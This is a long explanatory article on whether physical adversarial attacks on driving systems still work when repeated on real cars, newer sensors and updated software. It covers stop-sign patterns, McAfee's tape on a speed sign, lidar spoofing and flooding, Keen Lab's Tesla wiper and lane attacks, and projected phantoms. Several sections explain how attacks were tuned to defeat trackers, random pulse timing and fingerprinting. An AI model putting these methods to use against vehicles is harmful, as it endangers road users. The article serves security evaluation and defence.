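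The timing of successes matters as much as their number. If an attack always fails in the first of two intervals and always works in the second, its frame success rate is again 50 per cent, but over the whole encounter a hiding attack with this pattern never succeeds and an appearing attack always does. When Wang and colleagues compared a hiding and an appearing attack from the same earlier paper, the hiding attack was much harder, although frame rates could rank the appearing attack as harder. They also found that some design improvements that raised the frame success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised the success rate per encounter by only about one point.

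The team then re-scored the three attacks they had rebuilt for the car tests:

| Attack and detector | Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Predicted success per encounter (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, on the model used to compute it | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, on the model used to compute it | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, on the model used to compute it | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average over six newer detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

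Even with full access to the model, RP2 and FTE would rarely hide a stop sign for a car's whole approach. SIB keeps about half its score because it performs poorly in few intervals.

The 12.6 per cent average in the last row is higher than it would be if all the attacks had performed about equally. An attack that hides the sign in 39.1 per cent of frames can score at most 6 per cent over three intervals, and less over a larger number. A few combinations of attack and detector therefore probably did very well, while most did badly. The production cars showed a similar all-or-nothing pattern.

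### What the formulas assume

Multiplying the rates assumes that the intervals are independent, and they probably are not. The print, the car and the sunlight stay the same throughout a drive, so an attack that works in one interval is more likely to work in the next. In the extreme case, an attack would succeed in all five intervals of the example or in none, and both kinds of attack would succeed on half of all drives. Real drives are likely to fall between independence and this extreme, so SysHA probably understates how often hiding attacks succeed and SysAA probably overstates how often appearing attacks do.

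It is also unclear how the share of frames in which an attack hides a sign relates to its success over several seconds. If a car needs a full second of unbroken detection to memorise a sign, hiding the sign in every third frame could be enough to prevent it. If the car needs only one frame, an attack that hides the sign in 95 per cent of frames would nearly always fail over several seconds. The hidden-sign test shows that a view of 1 to 3 seconds is enough for the car to memorise a sign, but not how many detections it needs within that time.

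### Whether memory explains the failures on real cars

Memory looks like a good partial explanation for the low rate on production cars, because the predicted 12.6 per cent is close to the 6.67 per cent that the team measured. It cannot be the whole cause, because the one car without memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while C2, the car that missed the stop sign, has memory. Most of the patterns may have failed to transfer to the cars' detectors.

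The car without the memory is a weaker test than it seems, because even a brief detection could defeat an attack on it if that was enough to display the sign on the dashboard. Removing the memory might therefore not have helped a pattern that worked only part of the time.

The C2 results are more informative. To fool a car with this memory on all three drives, a pattern has to keep the sign out of memory throughout every approach. The two patterns that did this must have transferred to C2's detector very well.

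For the other cars with the memory, a tester cannot tell from the dashboard whether a pattern never worked or failed for only a single second. To find out, the tester could adapt the hidden-sign test by showing the car an altered sign for one second at each of several distances, clearing the memory each time, and noting the distances at which the car memorised the sign. This would measure the interval rates on the car itself instead of relying on rates from open detectors.

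### Slow tests and fast roads

The formula also shows roughly how much a slow approach helps a car against hiding attacks. Suppose the camera can see the sign for 50 metres, the car needs one second to memorise it, and a hiding attack works 90 per cent of the time in each one-second interval. At 5 mph, the speed used in the car tests, the approach takes about 22 seconds and the attack succeeds about 9 per cent of the time (0.9²²·⁴). At 35 mph, the approach takes just over three seconds and the attack succeeds about 71 per cent of the time.

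Low-speed tests may therefore understate the danger from hiding attacks and overstate the danger from appearing attacks. An appearing attack with a 10 per cent success rate per interval would succeed about 91 per cent of the time at 5 mph but 29 per cent at 35 mph.

These figures are inferences from the formula, and nobody has checked them by driving the same cars past the same prints at different speeds. They hold the rate per interval fixed, but motion blur at higher speeds might weaken a pattern. Speed also matters less if the intervals are strongly linked. Still, an attack that narrowly fails at 5 mph is worth testing again at the speed limit before anyone calls the car safe.

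### Whether the car stops in time

Five of the same researchers had already used a simulator to study how speed affects attacks. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether altered stop signs would make a self-driving car run the stop line. They printed signs for RP2, SIB and FTE, stood them at the roadside, and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road, and used those rates to decide when a simulated car would detect it.

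The simulated car had a standard tracker, a route planner from the open self-driving system Baidu Apollo, and speed control from the open driver-assistance system OpenPilot. It approached each sign ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At speeds where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, no altered sign made it cross the stop line, although the attacks' average success rates against the detectors reached 71.2 per cent.

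The 71.2 per cent average miss rate for RP2 on YOLOv2 is mostly due to distance. It covers nine stretches of road, and YOLOv2 could not detect even the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 66.4 per cent for the ordinary sign, so the attack added only about 5 points. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still cites the result as an example of an attack with a high success rate on the detector and no effect on the vehicle. Its argument for testing complete systems on real hardware is sound, but this result does not support it well.

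In the test of SIB on YOLOv3, the detector found the altered sign in 38.2 per cent of frames between 20 and 25 metres, compared with 80.1 per cent for the ordinary sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames. The car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, so the tracker was tracking the sign while there was still time to brake.

Wang's team also encountered a transfer failure unrelated to the car. They tested SIB with sign images from the original researchers, but Faster R-CNN missed the sign only at 40 to 45 metres, in about 47 per cent of frames. They suspected that their copy of the detector had different weights from the original study's.

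### Attacks designed around the braking distance

The team then redesigned RP2 and FTE to work where it mattered. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *Lf*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* here is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car moving at constant speed *v* with a camera taking *η* pictures a second, the number of frames at each size is proportional to

$$\frac{\eta L f}{v\, s^2}$$

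The sign therefore looks small in far more frames than it looks large. Earlier attacks sampled the sizes evenly during the calculation. The new version sampled them in proportion to 1/*s*² and ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop or could not yet see the sign.

The original versions had caused no violations in this set-up. The table shows the share of runs after the redesign in which the simulated car crossed the stop line. The team reported results only for speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

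| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The 10 per cent result also required smoothing the pattern. At 35 mph, the redesigned FTE made the car cross the line every time, with an average YOLOv5 miss rate of 62.3 per cent. The original RP2 caused no violations despite a higher miss rate of 71.2 per cent. Where the car is when the detector misses the sign can therefore matter more than how often the detector misses it.

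Violations also became more common as speed rose. The memory formula would suggest this, but part of the reason is that a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where these patterns work better. The braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the deceleration. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop, and one braking at 3.4 m/s² needs about 36.

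This difference changed the result for the original FTE attack. With hard braking, the car never crossed the line. With gentle braking, it crossed in 20 per cent of runs when the tracker dropped a sign after six missed frames, and in 50 per cent when the tracker dropped it after five and needed fewer detections to start tracking. Each setting had only about ten runs, so the gap between the two trackers could easily be chance, but the effect of braking is clearer. The team gave no matching results for an ordinary sign with gentle braking, so the attack may not have caused all of these violations.

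All of these results are simulated, and the attacks were computed with full access to the detector. The simulator discarded detections at random, frame by frame, so at a miss rate of 60 per cent, the detector would miss the sign in all of any given six consecutive frames less than 5 per cent of the time. In real video, misses probably come in longer runs, and a tracker drops the sign after a long run of misses. The simulation may therefore understate how well hiding attacks work, much as SysHA does.

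The reassuring result for the original attacks applies only to stop signs. The team also tested the adversarial T-shirt method of Xu and colleagues by adding its patterns digitally to videos of a pedestrian. Even without the redesign, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47 per cent of runs. With YOLOv3, the rate rose from zero at 25 mph to 80 per cent at 35 mph. Without a result for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, it is uncertain how much the pattern contributed to these collisions, but the tests do not show that tracking makes published hiding attacks harmless.

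### False signs and false tracks

Memory should help appearing attacks, and Ma and colleagues relied on this in discussing DiffSign. At night, the detector reported their false stop sign in only 47.8 per cent of frames, but they argued that spatial memorisation could turn this into complete success on a car. This is plausible because SysAA gives 96 per cent for the same rate over five intervals. However, they tested the production cars only on a sunny afternoon.

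A false sign may enter the car's memory too late to affect its driving. In Ma's simulations, DiffSign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs, while the older appearing attacks, including SIB's, never did. SIB's false sign worked only from about 15 metres away, which left the vehicle too little time to respond. That late detection would still count as a success under SysAA, which predicts whether a sign gets into memory, so a tester who cares about sudden braking also has to measure the braking.

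Tracking can make an error worse. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on the sensors of cars, robots and drones, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" in recorded driving data. After half a second, the tracker discarded the original car and its history, and the system could no longer predict where the vehicle would go. They changed the label in software, so the experiment shows a weakness in the tracker but does not show that a printed pattern could exploit it.

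Zhang's team agree that a hiding attack has to keep succeeding from frame to frame, because trackers tolerate occasional misses. They add that a misread sign leads to a traffic violation only in certain situations, and only if the car has no map data to fall back on. A car whose map includes stop signs may stop at one its camera never detects.

Other sensors can provide a similar backup for physical obstacles. However, of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only four on a system that combined several sensors.

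## Repeating attacks on newer cameras and lidar sensors

Carmakers also replace sensors, and an attack that worked on one generation may fail on the next. The altered speed limit sign that McAfee reported in 2020 is an example involving a camera. Other researchers have since made a much fuller comparison of generations of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

### From four stickers to a strip of tape

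McAfee's team spent 18 months on the project and began by reproducing published attacks, including the stop-sign stickers of Evtimov and colleagues. The team's stickers made a classifier connected to a webcam label a stop sign "Added Lane". The classifier still recognised signs with stickers in random places, so covering part of the sign did not explain the result. The team then turned to speed limit signs, because cars did not yet rely on stop signs for automatic functions such as braking.

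The team tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had a camera with the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems. The sticker attack worked almost immediately, and four stickers on a 35 mph sign made the car display 85. The team then removed stickers to find out when the attack would fail, but the car kept misreading the sign, even when the only alteration was a two-inch strip of black electrical tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

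By then the attack had little in common with the ones McAfee had rebuilt. A strip of tape needs no computation, and a 3 with a longer middle bar looks more like an 8. In McAfee's published lab examples, the stickers turned 35 into 45, but the car read 85, so the camera may have been responding to the shape of the digit all along. The result is weak evidence that computed patterns transfer to production cars, although McAfee presented it as transfer from an open classifier to a closed system.

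According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020), McAfee tested the Model X 125 times over four days with various sticker designs. Of those tests, 43 used the strip of tape, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them, or 58 per cent.

A misread sign affected the car's speed only if the driver then double-tapped a lever, which made the cruise control adopt the displayed limit. After a misreading, the double tap set the target speed to 85 mph every time. In the demonstration, the driver braked at about 50 mph. Stumpf (2020) points out in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that a car in front still took priority over any sign, so the tape would not have made the Tesla ram stopped traffic.

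### The newer camera and the cars already sold

McAfee also tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera. The vehicle did not appear to misread the sign, but McAfee called its testing "very limited". Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, so the 2020 vehicle was presumably another make, and the tests differed in more than the camera.

Even a few runs are informative because the tape worked so often before. If it still worked 58 per cent of the time, four runs in a row would fail only 3 per cent of the time (0.42⁴). If the rate had fallen to 10 per cent, all four would fail about two-thirds of the time. A short test can therefore show that the tape has become much less effective, but not that it has stopped working entirely.

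McAfee had also arrived at the strip by removing stickers during tests with the old camera. The newer camera might confuse other digits or need a different strip. Testing this would require repeating the whole search on the newer vehicle, and McAfee does not describe doing so.

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Mobileye replied that its more recent cameras handled such cases, but it announced no plans to fix the old platform. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). Owners could not upgrade to the newer hardware.

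Mobileye did not regard the tape as an attack. In a statement quoted by Beene (2020) in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, it said that such a sign could fool human drivers too and that the system was meant to assist a driver. McAfee had reported that many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape. This does not refute Mobileye's objection, because someone can overlook the tape and still read 85. Asking people what limit the sign showed would have helped to establish whether it fooled them too.

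The number of cars that kept the weakness is uncertain. Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable, all built between September 2014 and October 2016. Audi, Mazda and Nissan also used the EyeQ3, and he puts the total for all makes at up to 5.7 million, but he found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on those makes. The Register puts the number of vehicles with the EyeQ3 at over 40 million, but McAfee's own report gives that figure for Mobileye cameras in general.

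The tape could not fool the newest Teslas at the time, but only because they did not appear to read speed limit signs. A later software update could add that function.

Later tests of Mobileye and Tesla equipment used different attacks. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers altered a lottery advertisement so that a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device for cars, would detect one of the winning numbers as a 30 km/h sign. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* describes a team that inserted a few frames of a stop sign into the video on a digital billboard. The team had already fooled a Tesla with phantom images, and it fooled one with the newer HW3 hardware using an image that lasted 0.42 seconds.

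Neither experiment tests whether tape fools a newer Mobileye camera, but the billboard result suggests why some attacks still work after an upgrade. The tape made the camera confuse two digits, a mistake that a more accurate sign reader can avoid. The billboard showed a picture of a proper stop sign, which a more accurate reader may recognise just as easily.

### Lidar and the one sensor behind the early results

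A lidar fires a laser pulse and times its echo. The distance to the object is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *t* is the time between the pulse and its echo, and *c* is the speed of light. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the measured point by 1.5 metres. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a cloud of points, which a detector searches for cars and people.

In a spoofing attack, an attacker fires laser pulses into the lidar sensor, which registers them as echoes of its own pulses and records points in the wrong places. The attack can create the appearance of an object that is not there (an appearing attack) or remove the points on a real object (a hiding attack). To create a particular shape, the attacker has to synchronise the false pulses with the sensor's own, which is possible only if the sensor fires in a predictable order.

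*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier studies of lidar spoofing had relied almost entirely on one model, the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar from 2016. In one of those studies, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), researchers made the VLP-16 register up to 200 stable false points.

Sato's team first repeated the attack on the VLP-16 with better-adjusted equipment and injected more than 6,000 points, compared with about 4,000 in the best earlier work. The earlier team had also reported that daylight and distance weakened the attack, and had injected fewer than 1,000 points outdoors at 10 metres. Sato's team injected 6,514 at the same distance in daylight and suspected that the earlier equipment had been poorly calibrated.

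Some of the published limits were therefore limits of the attackers' equipment. This mattered because several proposed defences, including those in the 2020 paper, assumed that an attacker could not produce enough points to imitate a car convincingly, which takes about 2,000 for a nearby car.

### What the newer sensors stopped

Sato's team studied three older Velodyne sensors and six newer lidars. Five of the newer lidars vary the time between pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when the next pulse will come. The sixth, the Hesai XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting: it gives its pulses a recognisable pattern and is designed to ignore echoes without it. Both features offer some protection against attackers, but manufacturers added them to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

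The table covers the seven sensors for which the team gives full measurements. The last column gives results for a new hiding attack that floods the sensor with pulses and needs no synchronisation. Its percentages are of the points in the area the attack reached.

| Sensor | Protective feature | False points injected | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | 5,358 (78%) |
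| Velodyne VLP-32c (2017) | None | 9,711 | 8,778 (72%) |
| Ouster OS1-32 (2019) | Random timing | 28 | 28 (44%) |
| Intel RealSense L515 (2019) | Random timing | 321 | 206,000 (91%) |
| Livox Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | 19,200 (80%) |
| Robosense Helios (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 (25%) |
| Hesai XT32 (2020) | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 (2%) |

The team could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. On the newer sensors, random timing or fingerprinting prevented the necessary synchronisation. The VLP-32c is from the same maker and generation as the VLP-16, but it fires two pulses at once, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. The best earlier hiding attack, which also needs synchronisation, worked on both Velodyne sensors in the table but could not be used on any of the newer ones.

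Whether scattered false points still fool a car depends on the detector that processes the sensor's data. Sato and colleagues simulated this by adding the measured timing errors to a false car in recorded driving data. Across five detector designs trained on the same data, random timing cut the average success rate from at least 80 per cent to between 16 and 34 per cent. The training data made a bigger difference. The team tested versions of one design, PointPillars, trained on five different datasets. These versions detected the false car in 88 to 100 per cent of cases without random timing. With random timing, the average ranged from 10 per cent for the version from Baidu Apollo to 100 per cent for the version trained on nuScenes, a public dataset. Someone who tested the same new sensor with only one of these versions could have concluded that random timing nearly stopped the attack or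 that it had no effect, depending on the version.

Fingerprinting at the XT32's level lowered the success of appearing attacks by only 3 per cent on average, because many detectors recognise a car from 100 points or fewer. The same sensitivity helps against hiding attacks, since these detectors can still find a car that has lost most of its points. The versions of PointPillars that best resisted false cars were generally the easiest to make miss real cars.

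### The attack that needed no synchronisation

Flooding got round random timing because the attacker did not need to know when the next pulse would come. The clearest example was the L515, which accepted only 321 false points but lost 91 per cent of its real ones. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for 100 consecutive frames, or about ten seconds.

Two of the low figures in the table may understate how vulnerable the sensors are. The Helios has an unusually tall field of view, which lowers its average, but in the middle of the view, where cars and people appear, flooding worked about as well as on other sensors. The OS1-32 lost only 28 points because the team had no laser that matched its wavelength, so the result shows little about how well the sensor would resist a better-equipped attacker.

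The XT32's low figure was more convincing. The team fed the measured rates into a simulator in which a self-driving vehicle approached another car at 40 km/h. When the attack started 18 metres away or more, the vehicle hit the car in every run with the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios. It never hit the car with the XT32, even though flooding still hid the car from the detector in up to 32 per cent of cases. The team thought object tracking had probably kept following the car when the detector missed it, as it often did for altered road signs. A reader in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that fingerprinting kept hiding attacks from causing collisions.

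In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, overturned that conclusion in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their adapted flooding attack uses rough knowledge of when the sensor scans the target. It removed 96 per cent of the points on the XT32 and all of them on the AT128, another Hesai sensor with fingerprinting. The original attack never removed more than about 20 per cent on either.

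These figures are for an area 20 degrees wide, which is enough to hide one car. Over 60 degrees, removal on the XT32 fell to 38 per cent, so the attack cannot remove a whole scene as easily. In an outdoor test with the XT32, Apollo's detector missed a car 12 metres away 98 per cent of the time over 15 seconds. The earlier study used the same sensor model, and only the attack had improved.

### From a stationary sensor to a moving car

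The 2025 team also attacked sensors on a human-driven car as it passed a pedestrian standing beside the road. At 60 km/h, the car needed 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The original flooding attack on the Livox Horizon, which has random timing but no fingerprinting, hid the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of frames until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 metres.

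The result for the AT128, which has fingerprinting, is much less clear. The paper gives the attack's success rates and the detection rates without an attack. The last column shows 100 minus the detection rate, so that it can be compared with the success rate.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed under attack at 60 km/h | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 0% |
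| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 27% | 68% |

Beyond 40 metres the adapted attack worked very well. Between 20 and 30 metres, where a driver or computer would have to start braking, it made no visible difference. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's signal. That may be right, but at that distance the detector missed the pedestrian in half the frames even without the attack, so the test could not have shown a large effect. Closer than 10 metres, the detector did better under attack than without it, which suggests that the drives also differed in some other way.

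The paper's abstract mentions the attack on fingerprinting and then gives a success rate of at least 96 per cent at 60 km/h down to the braking distance. That rate comes from the Horizon, though readers could easily attribute it to the attack on fingerprinting.

The team's most dramatic test used an older sensor, a VLP-32c from 2017. A vehicle running the open self-driving system Autoware normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but hit it at 5 km/h under the original flooding attack. Flooding also works on several newer sensors, so a similar crash with one of them is plausible, but the team did not test this.

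In another run, the same vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. Its lidar, the VLP-32c, was one of the sensors on which the 2024 study could not draw a chosen shape. A flat wall across the road does not need a precise shape, so a sensor that blocks the published attack can still be vulnerable to a cruder version.

### Stronger fingerprints and later attacks

Lidar makers cannot use longer fingerprints without losing range. Eye safety limits the total laser power, so if a sensor splits each measurement into *N* pulses, each pulse gets 1/*N* of the power. Sato's team estimated that this reduces the range to about 1/√*N* of the original, so using four pulses instead of one would halve it.

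Researchers still treated the problem as open in 2026. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that existing protections do not prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian, and tries to reconstruct the scene from the sensor's full waveform. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a new lidar chip with stronger fingerprinting. Its designers assume that the attacker may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random settings for each pulse. This is a harder test than the original flooding attack, which the XT32 had already resisted.

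New attacks can also depend on abilities that newer sensors restrict. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used changing patterns of false points to mislead a vehicle about its own position. Random timing and fingerprinting make it harder to place false points accurately, so an attack that works on one lidar may fail on another that has these features.

### Why the two cases look different

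The Mobileye camera seems to have been fixed while the lidars remain vulnerable, but this may be partly because researchers tried harder to attack the lidars. McAfee briefly tested an attack developed on the old camera against a newer one and stopped when it failed. Sato's team started from a similar failure, but designed a new attack for the newer lidars and adapted it when fingerprinting blocked it. If they had stopped after the first failure, the newer lidars would have looked as safe as the newer camera.

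Flooding a lidar with light may be harder to prevent than a camera's misreading of one digit. A camera maker can retrain its sign reader to tell a 3 from an 8 without weakening the camera, but a lidar has to accept light from outside and has limited power for marking its own pulses. Newer cameras may still be vulnerable to other stickers, and Sato's 2024 lidar study could not include Waymo's private lidars or those that use 1,550-nanometre lasers, which may respond differently.

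## Software updates and the missing record of versions

A car usually keeps the same cameras for life, but its maker can change its software overnight with an over-the-air update, which is sent over a wireless connection. If someone repeats an attack after such an update, the system under test may have changed even if the car, the print and the road are the same. The tester often has no way to find out what changed.

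### What an update can change

An update can add a function that attackers can target. In 2015 Tesla's Version 7.0 software gave Model S cars automatic steering, using sensors that Tesla had fitted since October 2014, according to *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019). False lane markings could not have steered those cars before the update.

Other changes are invisible to the driver. Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reverse-engineered the software behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, for *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The team found that Tesla had replaced the code for tone mapping between versions. Tone mapping compresses the camera's wide range of brightness into the range that the neural network accepts. Every pixel passes through this step, so changing it can weaken a pattern tuned to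 the old version even if the network's weights stay the same.

The sensors a car uses can change too. Keen Lab's car relied on cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar. By 2025 Tesla used only cameras, according to *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025). Part of that change came with new cars, but Tesla also used software to disable the radar in older cars.

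Even a single version number may cover two different designs. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla switched motorway driving from hand-written rules to a single neural network in late September 2024, partway through the 12.5 series of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced driver-assistance package. A test reported as "FSD 12.5" could therefore have used either design.

Carmakers write release notes for drivers, so the notes cover new features and changes to the controls. They rarely list a new confidence threshold or a change in how long the tracker keeps an object in memory. Tesla's notes for test versions of FSD have sometimes listed retrained networks and percentage gains in accuracy, but those figures are for ordinary driving.

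Suppose a sticker fools a car in March and stops working after an update in April. The maker may have added pictures of the sticker to its training data, or it may have retrained the network to recognise cyclists better and changed the response to the sticker by accident. A driver couldn't tell which had happened. The difference matters because a deliberate fix is more likely to cover variants of the sticker, and the next retraining could undo an accidental fix.

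Carmakers do not normally let owners reinstall old software, so a tester usually cannot go back to the March version to see whether the attack works again. A tester with two matching cars can plan ahead and keep one on the old software by declining the update, but few outside testers have two.

The date of a test does not reliably identify the software version a car was running. *Towards Continuous Integration and Continuous Delivery in the Automotive Industry* (2016) found that Tesla gave no official release dates and that the same version seemed to reach different cars on different days, sometimes weeks apart. Owners had built their own public database, which logged more than 5,000 updates on over 1,000 cars during the life of version 7.1.

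### Keen Lab's wiper and lane attacks

Keen Lab documented its test car well, identifying it as a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1, which the report sometimes shortens to 18.6.1. The team had gained root access, meaning full control of the Autopilot computer, and used it to steer the car with a gamepad and to feed pictures directly into the car's neural networks and read the results.

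Since software 2017.50.3, Autopilot had controlled the wipers without a rain sensor. A neural network processed images from a wide-angle camera and produced a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen was to be wet. Tesla had compiled the network into a form that hid its workings, so Keen Lab could not work backwards through it and used particle swarm optimisation instead. The team started with 50 patterns of random noise, added each to a picture and used the car's network to score the results. It then moved each pattern towards both its own best version so far and the best pattern in the swarm, and repeated the process. The best pattern raised the score of one picture from 0.0113 to 0.8204, with hardly any visible change, and the wipers started.

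The report gives 0.25 as an example of the score that counted as a success. If an update had raised the wipers' threshold to 0.85, this picture would no longer have turned them on, although the network would still have given it the same wrong score. The wipers would also have been slower to respond to real rain.

That attack was digital, and a physical attacker can't control every pixel that a camera records. For a physical version, the team put a television in front of the car and optimised the image on the screen, using the car's camera and network to score it. Black and white specks barely raised the score. A computer-generated texture called Worley noise, which can resemble water or stone, worked as well as sprinkling water on the windscreen. Keen Lab does not report a success rate for the television attack.

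The team then tried to make a lane line disappear. Patches around a real line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would probably notice the patches. Keen Lab concluded that Autopilot was hard to fool in this way, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

Keen Lab suspected that training had taught the network to complete broken lines, so the team tested whether it would also detect a line where there was none. Three small squares added to an image made the network detect a false lane with high confidence. On the road, the team put small stickers across a junction, and the car followed them into the oncoming lane. If Keen Lab was right about the training data, the training that helped the car handle worn paint also helped the stickers work.

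The report does not give the number of times the car crossed the junction, or mention any runs without stickers. Such a control matters because a 2018 Autopilot might have drifted at an unmarked junction anyway. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a later study of lane attacks, also objects that the stickers were not tested on roads with lane lines, which the system was designed for.

### What Tesla said it had fixed

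Tesla said in a statement quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the "primary vulnerability" before Keen Lab reported the research. FreightWaves identifies this vulnerability as the steering flaw. Tesla said the other findings depended on someone artificially altering the car's surroundings. It did not consider them a realistic concern, because the driver can override Autopilot at any time and can operate the wipers by hand. The report did not qualify for a reward under Tesla's scheme for security researchers.

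| Finding on software 2018.6.1 | Fix named by Tesla or Keen Lab |
|---|---|
| Root access, which allowed remote steering | Tesla: updates in 2017 and 2018. Keen Lab: fixed in 2018.24 |
| Wipers started by a picture on a screen | None |
| Lane line hidden by patches | None |
| False lane made with stickers | None |

Keen Lab's script for gaining root access worked on version 2018.6.1, so the 2017 update alone cannot have blocked it. The lab's own account is more useful to someone repeating the work, because it gives both a version on which the script worked and a release that fixed the weakness. No comparable record exists for the last three rows. Tesla may have fixed those weaknesses later, removed them by accident or left them in place.

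The repair also made the perception attacks harder to study. Keen Lab notes that the stickers and the television work on an unhacked car, so anyone with a similar Tesla could try them. But the team had used root access to read the network's scores while designing the attacks. After 2018.24, a tester whose television failed to start the wipers could not use the same script to check whether the score was 0.24 or 0.01.

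### Projected phantoms on two Tesla computers

In the closest later test of the false lane, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected lane lines onto a road instead of using stickers. A Tesla Model X followed the lines towards oncoming traffic, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The car had Autopilot hardware 2.5, the same generation as Keen Lab's Model S. The result suggests that false lane markings could still mislead Autopilot, but a bright projected line differs from three stickers, and Threatpost doesn't give the software version.

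The project had begun with the Mobileye 630 PRO, which warns the driver but does not control the car. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a drone to project a 90 km/h sign beside a road with a 30 km/h limit, and the device displayed 90. In other tests, the device accepted speed signs in the wrong colours but rejected signs of the wrong shape. It read a sign for 88 km/h as 80 and one for 180 as 110. It could detect a sign projected for only 100 milliseconds.

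In 2020 the team fooled the same Mobileye device again, this time with a digital billboard, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a repost of a WIRED article. That attack needed an eighth of a second. The small difference from 100 milliseconds is weak evidence about the device, because the team had also changed the display.

Software can affect the result more than the attack does, as the stop sign test shows. When the researchers tested the Tesla with hardware 2.5, its stop sign recognition was experimental code that customers did not have. The researchers had changed the car's configuration to use it, and Tesla declined to comment on a car modified in this way. The researchers replied that they had not altered the functions that made the car brake for a projected pedestrian or follow projected lanes. They also told Threatpost that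 the experimental code was no longer in the firmware.

Tesla released a stop-sign function to customers in spring 2020, a few months before the team reported its billboard test on the newer HW3 computer. A year earlier, a projected stop sign would have had no effect on an ordinary Tesla, and a tester could easily have recorded the failed attack as evidence of good security.

The billboard test can't show when the weakness appeared or whether Tesla later removed it, because the published accounts identify the computer but not the software version. *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the nine frames inserted into a McDonald's advertisement and the 42-inch screen that showed them, but identifies the car only as a Tesla Model X.

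### The painted wall

Two videos from March 2025 come closer to a documented repeat. Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall* describes the original, in which the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. Critics objected that he had used basic Autopilot instead of FSD, and they questioned the multiple takes and the presence of a car supplied by Luminar, a lidar company.

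Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD switched on. His 2022 Model Y had the HW3 computer, FSD 12.5.4.2 and vehicle software 2025.2.6, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s FSD 13 Faces Mark Rober Wall Test* (2025). The car never stopped for the wall on its own, so Paul had to brake each time. He then tried a Cybertruck with the newer HW4 computer and FSD 13.2.8, a version that CBT News also reports. The Cybertruck showed the wall on its screen early and stopped in every run.

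It is tempting to credit the new software. But Paul changed the computer at the same time:

| | FSD 12.5.4.2 | FSD 13.2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| HW3 | Model Y did not stop | Not available in March 2025 |
| HW4 | Not tested | Cybertruck stopped every time |

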